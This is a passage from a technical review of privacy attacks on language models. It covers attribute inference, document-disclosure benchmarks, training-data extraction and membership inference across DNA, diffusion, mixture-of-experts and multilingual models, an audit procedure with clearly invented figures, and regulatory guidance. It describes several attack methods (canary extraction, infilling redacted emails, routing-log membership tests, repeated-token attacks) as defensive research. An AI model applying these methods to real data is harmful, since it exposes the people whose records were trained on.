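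The paper's summary gives the effect of model size as a rise in accuracy from 0.37 to 0.73. These figures appear to mix two measures. They match the earlier version's results for the Llama-2 pair, but 0.37 is the smaller model's accuracy with one guess and 0.73 is the larger model's with three:

| | First guess right | One of three guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 37.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama-2-13b | 53.5% | 73.1% |

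The larger model gained 16 points with one guess and 23 with three, not 36. Both gains still exceed the 15 points added by going from 7 to 70 billion parameters in the Reddit results. Some of the difference may come from how each team handled badly formatted answers. Staab and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4 often broke the required format, and they repaired the answers before scoring them.

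The current version cites Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B as evidence that accuracy rises with size, but also reports that Llama-2-13B did much worse than several smaller models. Both can be true, since Llama-2-13B can beat Llama-2-7B and still lose to newer 7B or 8B models from other families. Accuracy also rose from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B, yet Gemma-4-12B beat Qwen3-14B. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that size is a useful guide to accuracy only within a model family.

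Another problem with the comparison between Gemma and Qwen is that Gemma-4-12B also graded the free-text answers, such as locations and occupations, including its own. A model may grade answers more leniently when it would have given them itself. Repeating the grading with a different judge would show whether the ranking holds.

### Training data and depth

Makhlouf and colleagues also compared accuracy with three other properties of the models:

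| Model | Training tokens | Context window (tokens) | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | 4,096 | 32 |
| Llama-2-13b | 2 trillion | 4,096 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8b | 15 trillion | 8,192 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 15 trillion | 131,072 | 32 |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 8,192 | 32 |
| Mistral-NeMo | not given | 131,072 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8b | 36 trillion | 32,768 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14b | 36 trillion | 32,768 | 40 |
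| Gemma-7b | 6 trillion | 8,192 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-12b | not given | 262,144 | 48 |

Accuracy was most closely related to the amount of training data and least related to the number of layers. Llama-2-13b was less accurate than both Qwen3-8b, which has fewer layers, and Qwen3-14b, which has the same number.

A plausible reason is that many clues require knowledge. A model trained on more text has had more chances to learn where people make hook turns, but extra layers can't supply a fact the model never learned. GPT-4's results on Reddit fit this explanation. On five of the attributes, it was right 84.2% of the time when the human labellers had typically needed to look something up, and 77.9% when they had needed more reasoning but no search. But at most 51 labels were in the group that typically needed a search, so the difference could be chance.

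Models with longer context windows also tended to be more accurate, but the longer windows are unlikely to be the cause, because each text was a single reply to a question and would normally fit easily into even the smallest window.

Ten models are too few to separate these influences, and they are not all independent. Only seven have a published token count, and there are only four distinct counts among them, one for each generation of a model family. Qwen3 differs from Llama-2 in amount of data, but also in data quality, architecture, post-training and release date, any of which could produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, researchers would have to train one architecture on several amounts of text, then repeat this with different numbers of layers.

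### Disclosure that follows ability

A related kind of leak occurs when an assistant reveals the contents of a confidential document it has read. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured this in *TRAP: Benchmark for Task-completion and Resistance to Active Privacy-extraction*, which is unrelated to the *TRAP* paper on fine-tuning by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. They tested 22 models on 500 cases involving documents such as passports, payslips and contracts. They asked each model to do a job that needed private details, such as filling in the fields of an identity check, and separately asked it to disclose one of those details.

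Task accuracy is the share of cases in which the model chose the right tool and filled in every field correctly. The privacy score is the share in which its answer to the second request did not contain the private detail. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Task accuracy | Privacy, all documents | Privacy, text only | Privacy, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 23.8 | 20.4 | 10.0 | 29.5 |
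| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.6 | 30.8 | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.6 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.2 | 8.8 | 1.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 61.2 | 26.4 | 11.0 | 28.5 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.6 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 44.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 25.4 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 |

Across all 22 models, those with higher privacy scores tended to do worse at the task, with a correlation of about −0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B, which anyone can download, scored almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on both measures. Within the Qwen family, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters changed neither score by more than a point.

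A weak model can look private because the benchmark counts any answer without the correct detail as protecting privacy. A model that misreads a passport number gets the same credit as one that refuses to reveal it. Phi-4-multimodal had the highest overall privacy score, but it revealed the detail 93% of the time when the document was plain text, which is easier to read than an image. Moon and colleagues attribute the generally higher scores on images to reading errors. A developer who chose Phi-4 for its privacy score would mostly be getting a model that reads scanned documents poorly, and an update that fixed this would probably remove the protection.

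Low ability doesn't guarantee even this accidental protection. InternVL3.5-4B completed only a quarter of the tasks but revealed the requested detail 85% of the time. Completing a task required getting the right tool and every field correct, while a leak required only one correct value, so a model could fail most tasks and still leak. The pattern also fails between Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B, where task accuracy and the privacy score both rose.

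The scores were low partly because the default instructions did not tell the models to protect private details. Adding such an instruction reduced leaks but also lowered task accuracy. Replacing each private value with a code before the model saw the document worked much better. When the replacement was exact, every model tested scored at least 90% on privacy, whatever its size. They could still do the task because the tool converted the codes back.

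This defence does not carry over to attribute inference, because there the model can deduce a secret from words that don't state it, whereas in the document benchmark it only has to copy a secret written in the text. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, names and numbers from the Reddit comments, and GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

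The two leaks also differ in who chooses the model. A company decides which assistant reads its documents, so its risk depends partly on how that model behaves. When someone posts online, the attacker chooses the model and can use the most capable one available. Llama-2-7b's poor score on attribute inference therefore does not protect people whose posts are public.

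## Several attacks run on the same models, by architecture and by language

A model that resists one attack can be vulnerable to another. Hayes and colleagues, for example, could extract almost none of the texts that LiRA flagged most confidently as training data. Running several attacks on the same models can show whether such differences depend on a model's design. The Enron experiment showed no consistent difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo, but both are transformers that predict the next token, and models of DNA vary much more in design.

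### Four models of DNA

Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on models that treat DNA as text in a four-letter alphabet (*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*). DNA is especially sensitive because a few hundred genetic variants can identify most people, nobody can change their genome after a leak, and relatives share much of it.

The four models were:

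- **SimpleDNALM** (12.9 million parameters), a small transformer that the researchers built themselves. It predicts the next letter and can look back directly at any earlier one.
- **DNABERT-2** (117 million), a masked encoder. It learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, and one token can cover several letters.
- **HyenaDNA** (14.2 million), a convolutional model. It also predicts the next letter, but it uses long learned filters to combine information from across the sequence.
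- **Evo** (7 billion), a state-space model. It predicts the next letter mainly from a running summary of the sequence so far.

The researchers trained all the weights of the first three models and used LoRA adapters for Evo. Each run used 1,000 training sequences and 200 test sequences, all 256 letters long, from one of four sources: random letters, the bacterium *E. coli*, yeast, or a benchmark of promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on).

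The training data also included 100 planted "canaries", random strings of 64 letters that a model could learn only from training. A quarter of the canaries occurred once, and the others 5, 10 or 20 times.

The first attack compares perplexities. Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss, so a model that guesses evenly among four letters has a perplexity of 4. The perplexity gap is

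$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{perplexity on test sequences}}{\text{perplexity on canaries}}$$

A gap above 1 means the model predicts canaries better than unseen DNA. In the extraction attack, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a canary and searched for the most likely continuations, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. For membership inference, they used a simpler version of LiRA, fitting one curve to the losses of all training sequences and another to the losses of all test sequences.

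The table gives the range of average results across the data sources.

| Model | Perplexity gap | Canaries extracted | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 1.00–1.02 | 45–51% | 0.72–0.76 |
| DNABERT-2 | 1.51–1.61 | 9–17% | 0.71–0.74 |
| HyenaDNA | 0.53–0.96 | 15–23% | 0.73–0.74 |
| Evo, real DNA | 1.50–1.53 | 100% | 0.70–0.79 |
| Evo, random letters | 1.29 | 67% | 0.74 |

DNABERT-2 had the largest perplexity gap but leaked few canaries, while SimpleDNALM leaked about half of them with almost no gap. On the promoter data, Evo leaked every canary but had the lowest membership AUC of the four models.

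Size does not explain these differences well. DNABERT-2 has nine times as many parameters as SimpleDNALM but was much harder to extract from. SimpleDNALM and HyenaDNA are nearly the same size, yet extraction succeeded two to three times as often on SimpleDNALM.

### What the designs could explain

DNABERT-2 learned to fill gaps using context on both sides, but the extraction attack gives it only the start of a sequence to continue. It could therefore predict a training sequence with low loss without being able to generate it in order. Nemecek and colleagues suggest this explanation but note that they did not separate this effect from those of model size and tokenization. Tokenization might matter because splitting a canary into a prompt and a continuation can also split a token, so the model sees different tokens from the ones it trained on.

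SimpleDNALM was trained on the same task that the extraction attack uses. The attack's search also needs the right letter only to rank near the top at each step, even if its probability is barely higher than the others'. A model can therefore be extractable without a large fall in perplexity. As in ordinary text, repetition had a strong effect. The attack extracted about 8 to 12% of the canaries that occurred once from SimpleDNALM, and 88 to 100% of those that occurred 20 times.

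HyenaDNA's filters may be worse than attention at recalling an exact string, but its resistance depended on the length of the canary. In a further test on random letters and *E. coli*, HyenaDNA leaked 74% and 68% of 32-letter canaries, about twice SimpleDNALM's 36%. With 128-letter canaries, HyenaDNA leaked 20% and 14%, while SimpleDNALM leaked 62% and 48%. An auditor could therefore reverse the ranking of these two models by choosing a different canary length.

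Evo's result shows that adapters do not always prevent extraction, although they greatly reduced membership leakage in Ilić and colleagues' tests. It does not show how much Evo's size contributed, because Evo also differed from the other models in architecture, tuning method, pretraining data and learning rate, which was 2.5 times as high. Testing several sizes of Evo with the same settings would isolate the effect of size.

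The lower extraction rate on random letters averages three very different runs, which extracted 5%, 96% and 100% of the canaries from Evo. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that real DNA gives the model helpful context. This explanation is weak because the canaries in every dataset were random strings with no biological clues.

The stopping rule is a more likely cause. Training stopped when the loss on test sequences no longer improved, which can happen very early with random data, as it did in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests. The run with 5% extraction had almost no perplexity gap, so training probably stopped before the model had memorized much.

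### Problems with the DNA measurements

The perplexity results may not describe the canaries. In a separate check, the researchers tested whether someone inspecting the data could spot the canaries. Canaries had 64 letters and the other training sequences had 256, so sequence length should have separated them with an AUC of 1.0. The AUC was only 0.506, so the labels in that check were probably mixed up.

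The same error could have affected the main results. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the average perplexity on canaries was within about 2% of that on ordinary training sequences. This would be surprising if the canaries were random strings, often repeated many times, but normal if they were a random sample of the training data. In that case, the gap would measure memorization of the training data as a whole.

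In that case, SimpleDNALM's results would no longer conflict. The model would have memorized little of the ordinary data, which mostly occurred once, and much more of the canaries that occurred 10 or 20 times. The extraction results are less doubtful, since extraction rose steeply with the number of copies, which suggests that the researchers had the right canaries for that test.

Two of the models also have implausible perplexities. HyenaDNA's averages ranged from 15 to 62, much worse than the 4 it would get by guessing randomly among four letters. Either it fitted the data very badly or the scoring was wrong, so its low extraction rate is weak evidence that convolution protects privacy. DNABERT-2 had a perplexity of 2.69 on unseen random letters, where even a perfect model could not get below 4. The score presumably included tokens that the model could see. The perplexities of these two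 models are not comparable with those of the others.

The membership AUCs are suspiciously similar, ranging from 0.70 to 0.79 across all combinations. The training data contained 1,000 ordinary sequences and a total of 900 copies of the 100 canaries, and the paper does not state whether the attack counted these copies as members. If it did, their shorter length could make them easy to distinguish from test sequences. An attack that recognized every canary copy and guessed on everything else would have an AUC of about 0.74. Repeating the attack on the ordinary sequences alone would show how much the models really leaked.

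Even with perfect measurements, comparing four models could not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in size, training objective, tokenization and tuning method. The results are better evidence that different attacks can rank the same models differently. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* reports similar evidence from ordinary text, where changing the membership score used to rank candidate texts did little to improve extraction.

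### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models allow a better comparison of training objectives. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order.

In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary language model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, using the same data and tokenizer. They fine-tuned both on the Enron emails, then prompted them with the 100 tokens before each of 3,000 email addresses. The ordinary model had at least a 50% chance of producing each of 213 addresses within 10,000 attempts, compared with 16 addresses for the diffusion model.

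LLaDA-8B, a much larger diffusion model that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, reached 179. It leaked slightly less than an ordinary model about one-seventh its size, although it had trained on about 150 times as much text. When LLaDA-8B filled in all the hidden tokens in a single step, the count fell to 9.

These tests supplied only the text before the address. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, considered an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data, perhaps released under a court order. The attacker can then supply the text on both sides of the missing address. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned three models on 10,000 Enron emails and measured the share of addresses recovered:

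| Attack | Llama-2-7B (ordinary) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | Dream-7B (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 35.9% | 16.3% | 2.9% |
| 16 guesses, ranked using the text after it | 49.9% | 23.4% | 4.7% |
| Filling the gap from both sides | not applicable | 40.5% | 10.8% |

LLaDA-8B leaked more addresses under the attack that worked best on it than Llama-2-7B did under the simplest attack. Llama-2-7B was still the most exposed when each model faced the attack that worked best on it. The type of data also mattered, since the gap-filling attack recovered more phone numbers from Dream-7B (35.8%) than from LLaDA-8B (28.9%).

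The same caution applies to DNABERT-2, which Nemecek and colleagues tested only with the beginnings of canaries. Giving it both ends and hiding the middle would suit its design better. The attack might still fail, because several earlier studies that Wang and Asokan cite failed to extract personal details from BERT models by filling in blanks.

Diffusion models can still be vulnerable to membership inference when little of their training data can be extracted. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on arXiv papers and tested attacks on it. Most attacks designed for ordinary models had AUCs near 0.5, but their own attack, SAMA, reached 0.850. SAMA hides many different sets of tokens and counts how often the fine-tuned model predicts them better than the base model does.

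The diffusion models also rank differently under extraction and membership inference. Wang and Asokan supplied the beginnings of passages from a benchmark based on the Pile and extracted 0.18% exactly from LLaDA-8B and 0.04% from Dream-7B. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) ran membership inference on six kinds of text from the same benchmark and got a higher average AUC for Dream-7B (0.942) than for LLaDA-8B (0.902). Each team fine-tuned its own models, so different training settings may have contributed to the reversal.

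### Routing records

Some architectures produce information that an ordinary model does not. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Operators may record this routing to monitor the system or balance its load.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, found that such records can help reveal whether a text was in the fine-tuning data. Adding them to a strong attack based on the model's outputs improved detection for all three models and all three kinds of text tested. The improvement remained when they left the router unchanged during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still changes the internal representations the router receives, so its choices can reflect membership even if the router itself has memorized nothing.

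An operator can reduce this risk by restricting who can see the records. Adding noise to the records also helped, but made them less useful for monitoring. A test that used only the model's outputs would miss this leakage, whatever the model's size.

### Four languages and three attacks

The language of the training text may also influence which attacks succeed. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) fine-tuned models on English, Spanish, French and Italian text from a multilingual medical corpus. They selected 10,000 sentences and trained on 80% of them.

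The extraction attack prompted GPT-style models with part of a sentence and counted how many different training passages they reproduced. The other two attacks used BERT-style models that sorted texts by length. One measured counterfactual memorization, the difference in loss on a text between models that did and did not train on it. The other was membership inference based on the models' confidence.

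| | Italian | Spanish | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages extracted, 5-word prompts | over 8,000 | over 6,000 | about 1,200 | under 1,000 |
| Membership inference accuracy | 0.51–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Redundancy | 8.69 | 7.38 | 7.22 | 7.77 |
| Inflected forms per word | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Syntactic entropy | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.90 |
| Average word length (letters) | 5.99 | 5.79 | 5.48 | 5.78 |

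Italian leaked most under extraction, and its extraction count rose above 13,000 with longer prompts. English leaked least with short prompts but was the most exposed to membership inference. Membership inference was least accurate on French, where it did no better than guessing, but a few French texts had the highest counterfactual memorization scores.

The English membership result is less alarming than it looks, because the attack was mainly useful for ruling texts out. It was right 98% of the time when it called a text a non-member, but 54% of the time when it called a text a member.

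Mishra and colleagues link the high extraction in Italian to the language's long words and sentences and to its redundancy, meaning how well neighbouring words predict each other. They suggest that French text is harder to extract because French words have more inflected forms, so exact phrases recur less often. They attribute English's exposure to membership inference to its high syntactic entropy, a measure of variety in grammatical relations.

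These explanations fit only some of the results. Spanish is less redundant than English, but with short prompts the attack extracted more than six times as many passages in Spanish as in English. The paper calls Spanish relatively resilient, which is true for counterfactual memorization but not for extraction. In one place it also calls English leakage with short prompts "pronounced", although English had the lowest count.

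The paper lists six linguistic features, including capitalization and vocabulary richness. Only syntactic entropy ranks the four languages in the same order as extraction with short prompts, but in reverse, so languages with lower entropy had more extraction. Mishra and colleagues had expected higher entropy to increase memorization. The match is weak evidence because four languages have only 24 possible rankings. Even if the six features were independent and had nothing to do with leakage, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one matched the extraction ranking, forwards or backwards.

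The models are a more obvious explanation for the differences, since each language had its own base models, with different pretraining data and tokenizers. The English model used for extraction was DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 that may have had less capacity to memorize than the others. The attacks could also have given conflicting results because extraction used GPT-style models and the rest used BERT-style models. To separate language from these factors, researchers could fine-tune copies of one multilingual model on translations of the same sentences and run every attack on each copy.

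## Assessing a model's vulnerability without relying on its size

A developer choosing between a small and a large model needs measurements on its own data, against the attacks it is likely to face. The experiments so far suggest this procedure:

1. Write down the secret, whose it is, and what the attacker can see and do.
2. Choose at least one attack for each place where the secret could be.
3. Set aside non-members at random before training.
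4. Compare sizes within one model family, once on the same data and once on data that grows with the model.
5. Repeat every training run with several seeds.
6. Report the worst result for each dataset as well as the average.

### Choosing the secret and the attacks

"Is this model private?" is too vague to test. A better question is whether a customer with chat access could find out that a named patient's letter was in the fine-tuning data. Makhlouf and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which the leak arises, the access the attacker needs, and whether the attack reveals a whole record or one attribute. An assessment could use a similar list:

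| Where the secret is | Attacks to run | What to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Extraction with real opening text, and membership inference | Similar text the model has never seen |
| Fine-tuning data | Membership inference with the base model as reference, and extraction of the secret itself | A random part of the dataset, held back from training |
| Attached database | Membership questions, and requests to print documents | Documents held back from the database |
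| A person's public posts | Attribute inference with the best model an attacker could get | Always guessing the most common answer |

A fine-tuned model can leak both its pretraining data and its fine-tuning data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four audits: the pretraining data in the base model, the fine-tuning data, both together, and the pretraining data again after fine-tuning. The last audit matters because a company that fine-tunes a public model on harmless text can still expose other people's data. After fine-tuning, Pythia-1B could often still reproduce more than 460 memorized passages from its pretraining data. Of four fine-tuning methods, the one that reduced this number most still left about 430.

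The split has to be random and made before training, because splitting by date can create a false trend with model size. If the question is about people rather than texts, all of a person's records should go on the same side of the split.

The right way to compare model sizes depends on whether the training data will grow with the model. A clinic with one set of letters needs to compare small and large models trained on those same letters. A developer planning a larger model with more training text needs a comparison in which the larger model also gets more text. If there is no extra text for the large model, the developer can train the small one on less.

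### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm fine-tunes a 1B and an 8B model from one family on the same customer support chats and, separately, on the same patient letters. It uses three seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which makes 12 fine-tuned models.

It runs two membership attacks on each. One uses a loss threshold, and the other compares the model's loss with the base model's. The table gives the percentage of members identified at a 1% false positive rate.

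| Data and attack | 1B, three seeds | 1B average | 8B, three seeds | 8B average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats, loss | 7.0, 6.1, 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.5, 4.4, 3.8 | 3.9 | −2.7 |
| Chats, reference | 15.7, 14.0, 15.0 | 14.9 | 8.0, 9.5, 8.3 | 8.6 | −6.3 |
| Letters, loss | 5.1, 4.9, 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.7, 4.6, 3.9 | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Letters, reference | 10.0, 9.1, 10.6 | 9.9 | 14.9, 14.2, 13.2 | 14.1 | +4.2 |
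| Average of all four | | 9.15 | | 7.75 | −1.4 |

On average, the larger model is safer by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of ± 0.8, so the difference isn't just noise. But the reference attack identifies more patients with the larger model. If the training data held one letter from each of 10,000 patients, the attack would identify about 1,410 of them with the 8B model and 990 with the 1B model.

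The interaction measures how much the effect of size depends on the data. For the reference attack, it is the change on letters minus the change on chats:

$$I = (14.1 - 9.9) - (8.6 - 14.9) = 4.2 - (-6.3) = 10.5$$

Its uncertainty comes from the variation between seeds. The variances of the four groups of three results are 0.73, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.73, so the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.73 + 0.63 + 0.57 + 0.73}{3}} \approx 0.94$$

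If seeds cause about the same variation in every group, the four groups together provide eight degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a 95% interval is then 2.31, which gives 10.5 ± 2.2. The interaction is over seven times as large as the average effect, so a single figure for "the effect of size" would not describe either dataset well.

An interaction can occur without a reversal. If the changes had been −6 and −1, the interaction would be 5, but the larger model would be safer on both datasets. The firm therefore also needs the change on each dataset, which is −6.3 ± 1.5 for chats and +4.2 ± 1.5 for letters.

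The result also depends on the choice of attack. If the firm used only the loss attack, it would measure a change of −0.8 ± 0.9 on letters and see no sign of a problem. To compare the attacks, it should first subtract one attack's result from the other's for each model, because the same random variation in training affects both. On letters, the reference attack's advantage over the loss attack grows by 5.0 ± 1.0 points from the small model to the large one.

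This experiment used the same datasets for both model sizes. To see what happens when the data grows with the model, the firm could train the 1B model on an eighth of each dataset and reuse the 8B results. That would require six more 1B models, bringing the total to 18.

### Reporting the worst result

Nemecek and colleagues summarize each DNA model by its highest score over all attacks and datasets, reasoning that a model is as exposed as its weakest point. In the invented example, this would give 14.9 for the 1B model and 14.1 for the 8B model, which again hides the reversal. If we instead take the highest score on each dataset, the 1B model scores 14.9 on chats and 9.9 on letters, while the 8B model scores 8.6 on chats and 14.1 on letters. The firm could then reasonably use the 8B model for chats and the 1B model for letters.

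Taking the highest result also favours lucky ones. If eight attacks were equally good and their results varied independently, the highest result would be about 1.4 standard deviations too high on average. A simple remedy is to use one seed to pick the strongest attack, then report that attack's results on the other seeds.

It also matters whether the auditor takes the maximum across attacks before or after averaging over seeds. On random letters, extraction from Evo averaged 67% over three runs, one of which leaked very little. Nemecek and colleagues took the maximum in each run first, so a different attack set the score for the low-leakage run and the average rose to 0.82. Either figure is defensible, but the reader needs to know which one is reported. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary, since extracting half the canaries counts the same as a membership AUC of 0.75.

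### When a small model can stand in for a large one

Testing a small model takes less compute, and if it leaks, there is good reason to expect a leak in a larger model from the same family trained with the same data and recipe. Borkar and colleagues found that larger models also memorize many sequences that smaller ones do not, so finding no leak in the small model is much weaker evidence that the larger one has none.

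A small model can also help in choosing between training methods. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary training with a method that also teaches a model to fill gaps in a text. The comparison had the same result at 1 and 3 billion parameters. However, the 1B models produced too few exact copies of passages for a stable comparison, so the researchers had to measure partial overlap instead. The small models were useful for comparing the methods, but not for estimating how often a larger model would reproduce a passage.

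Testing only the large model is not reliable either. For its general safety tests, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) follows the rule that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. In the invented example, a tester who followed that rule would miss the small model's greater exposure on chats.

Training methods can change or remove a size trend. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that memorization after ordinary fine-tuning was 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B, 18.0% for Llama 3 8B and 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. A method based on Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective, lowered the 8B model's rate to 6.3%, about half that of the much smaller Pythia model fine-tuned without it.

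The developers of Apertus, a family of openly released models, pretrained them with Goldfish loss and planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the data up to 128 times. According to *Apertus* (2025), the continuations from both the 8B and the 70B model resembled the planted text no more than unrelated Gutenberg text would. The test measured whether the models reproduced long passages, so it doesn't rule out membership inference or the leak of something as short as a phone number.

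A size trend therefore supports claims only about the model family, training recipe, data and attack that produced it. An auditor could say that the reference attack identified more patients when run on the firm's 8B model than on its 1B model. Those results would not justify a prediction for a 70B model, a claim about another developer's 8B model, or a promise to any individual patient.

### Memorization rates that developers publish

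Some developers test their models for memorization before release. Google takes a large sample of training documents, gives the model 50 tokens from each, and compares the next 50 tokens it generates with those in the document. An exact match counts as exact memorization, and a continuation that differs by at most 10% counts as approximate memorization.

The Gemma 3 report charts memorization rates on a logarithmic scale and doesn't give percentages in the text. The rates for the 4B, 12B and 27B models differed only slightly, while the 1B model memorized less. All four sizes memorized far less than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. A later Google report, *VaultGemma* (2025), attributes the decline across generations to changes in architecture and training recipe.

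The nearly equal rates don't show that size has no effect, because the amount of training data also differed:

| Gemma 3 model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion | about 2,000 |
| 4B | 4 trillion | about 1,000 |
| 12B | 12 trillion | about 1,000 |
| 27B | 14 trillion | about 520 |

From 4B to 12B, the data grew in proportion to the model, so the capacity account would predict little change in the rate. From 12B to 27B, the number of parameters more than doubled but the data grew by only a sixth, and the rate still barely changed. Models of all sizes also learned partly by imitating a larger model's predictions, which could affect what they memorized.

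The size of the decline in memorization over time also depends on what counts as a match. *Gemma* (2024) reports that including approximate matches raised the rate by about half for the first Gemma models. For Gemma 3, including them raised it about 24-fold. Exact copying therefore fell much faster than memorization as a whole, so a developer who counted only exact copies would report a greater improvement.

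The choice of sample also affects how much a model seems to memorize. The first Gemma team tested its models on text that Google had used to compare its older PaLM models. Gemma had trained on little of that text and seemed to memorize much less than PaLM. A different estimate put Gemma's memorization rate close to PaLM's.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same kind of test on over 700,000 documents, again with lower rates than for earlier models. Google also checked the memorized outputs of Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2 models with a tool that detects possible personal information, and found none. This is fairly reassuring because the tool tends to flag too much, but it also depends on how many outputs were checked. Finding none in 1,000 outputs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

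Google also tested the Gemini models with an attack that fills the context with one repeated token, which can make a chat model abandon its usual behaviour. The Gemini 2.5 models did so in about 59% of 3,750 attempts, and around 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data. If the 0.2% is a share of replies, only four or five replies matched.

Tests that use one prompt and one reply per document miss some of what an attacker could get. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) found that they underestimate extraction even when the attacker makes only a modest number of attempts. The paper proposes computing the probability $p$ of the true continuation and, from it, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts:

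$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

This needs no extra queries if the tester can see token probabilities, but it won't find text that the model produces only in response to other prompts. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that other attacks on a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model found an additional 11% of memorized sequences that the standard test had missed.

Developers don't always publish these rates. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the training data to remove certain personal information and reduce recitation, but it gives no memorization rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the report whether the earlier decline continued.

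### When European regulators accept that a model is anonymous

European Union data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the national regulators who judge such claims, tells them in Opinion 28/2024 to decide case by case.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both conditions take into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time involved. The opinion sets no numerical limit for either likelihood.

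The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. In the invented example, an attack that confidently identifies 14% of patients would be a serious problem even if the average over all the tests were close to chance. Google's memorization rates are averages over large samples, so they can't show whether the likelihood is insignificant for a person whose details appear on a hundred pages.

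The opinion lists attacks that a developer might test, including membership inference, attribute inference and the reproduction of training data. According to the opinion, passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use.

The opinion says the documents that regulators should ideally check may include the ratio of training data to the number of parameters, with an analysis of its effect on the model. They may also cover who tested the model, when, how and with what results. No single item is conclusive. For example, a regulator would have learned little from the ratio alone about the Enron addresses, which leaked mainly because they occurred so often. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the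 developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The EDPB's work programme for 2024 and 2025 also included guidelines on anonymisation, on pseudonymisation and on collecting web data for generative AI.

### Different leakage under the same formal guarantee

The EDPB gives differential privacy as an example of a technique regulators should look for. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small failure probability $\delta$. Developers usually provide it by limiting how much each record can change the model and adding random noise during training.

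A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. If $\delta$ is negligible, the guarantee limits the AUC of any membership attack on a single record to

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 0.525 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.88 for $\varepsilon = 2$. For $\varepsilon = 8$, it is 0.9997, so the formal guarantee allows almost perfect detection. Any protection at that level must come from how the noise affects actual attacks, which the developer can only find out by testing.

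Marek and colleagues ran such tests on Pythia-1B. They fine-tuned it with four methods on several datasets and attacked it with RMIA, using a reference model trained the same way on a different part of the data. The table gives the AUC at $\varepsilon = 8$.

| Method | Chat dialogues (SAMSum) | German Wikipedia | Books | GitHub code | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning (adds trained vectors to the input) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
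| LoRA adapter | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| All weights | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Last layer only | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

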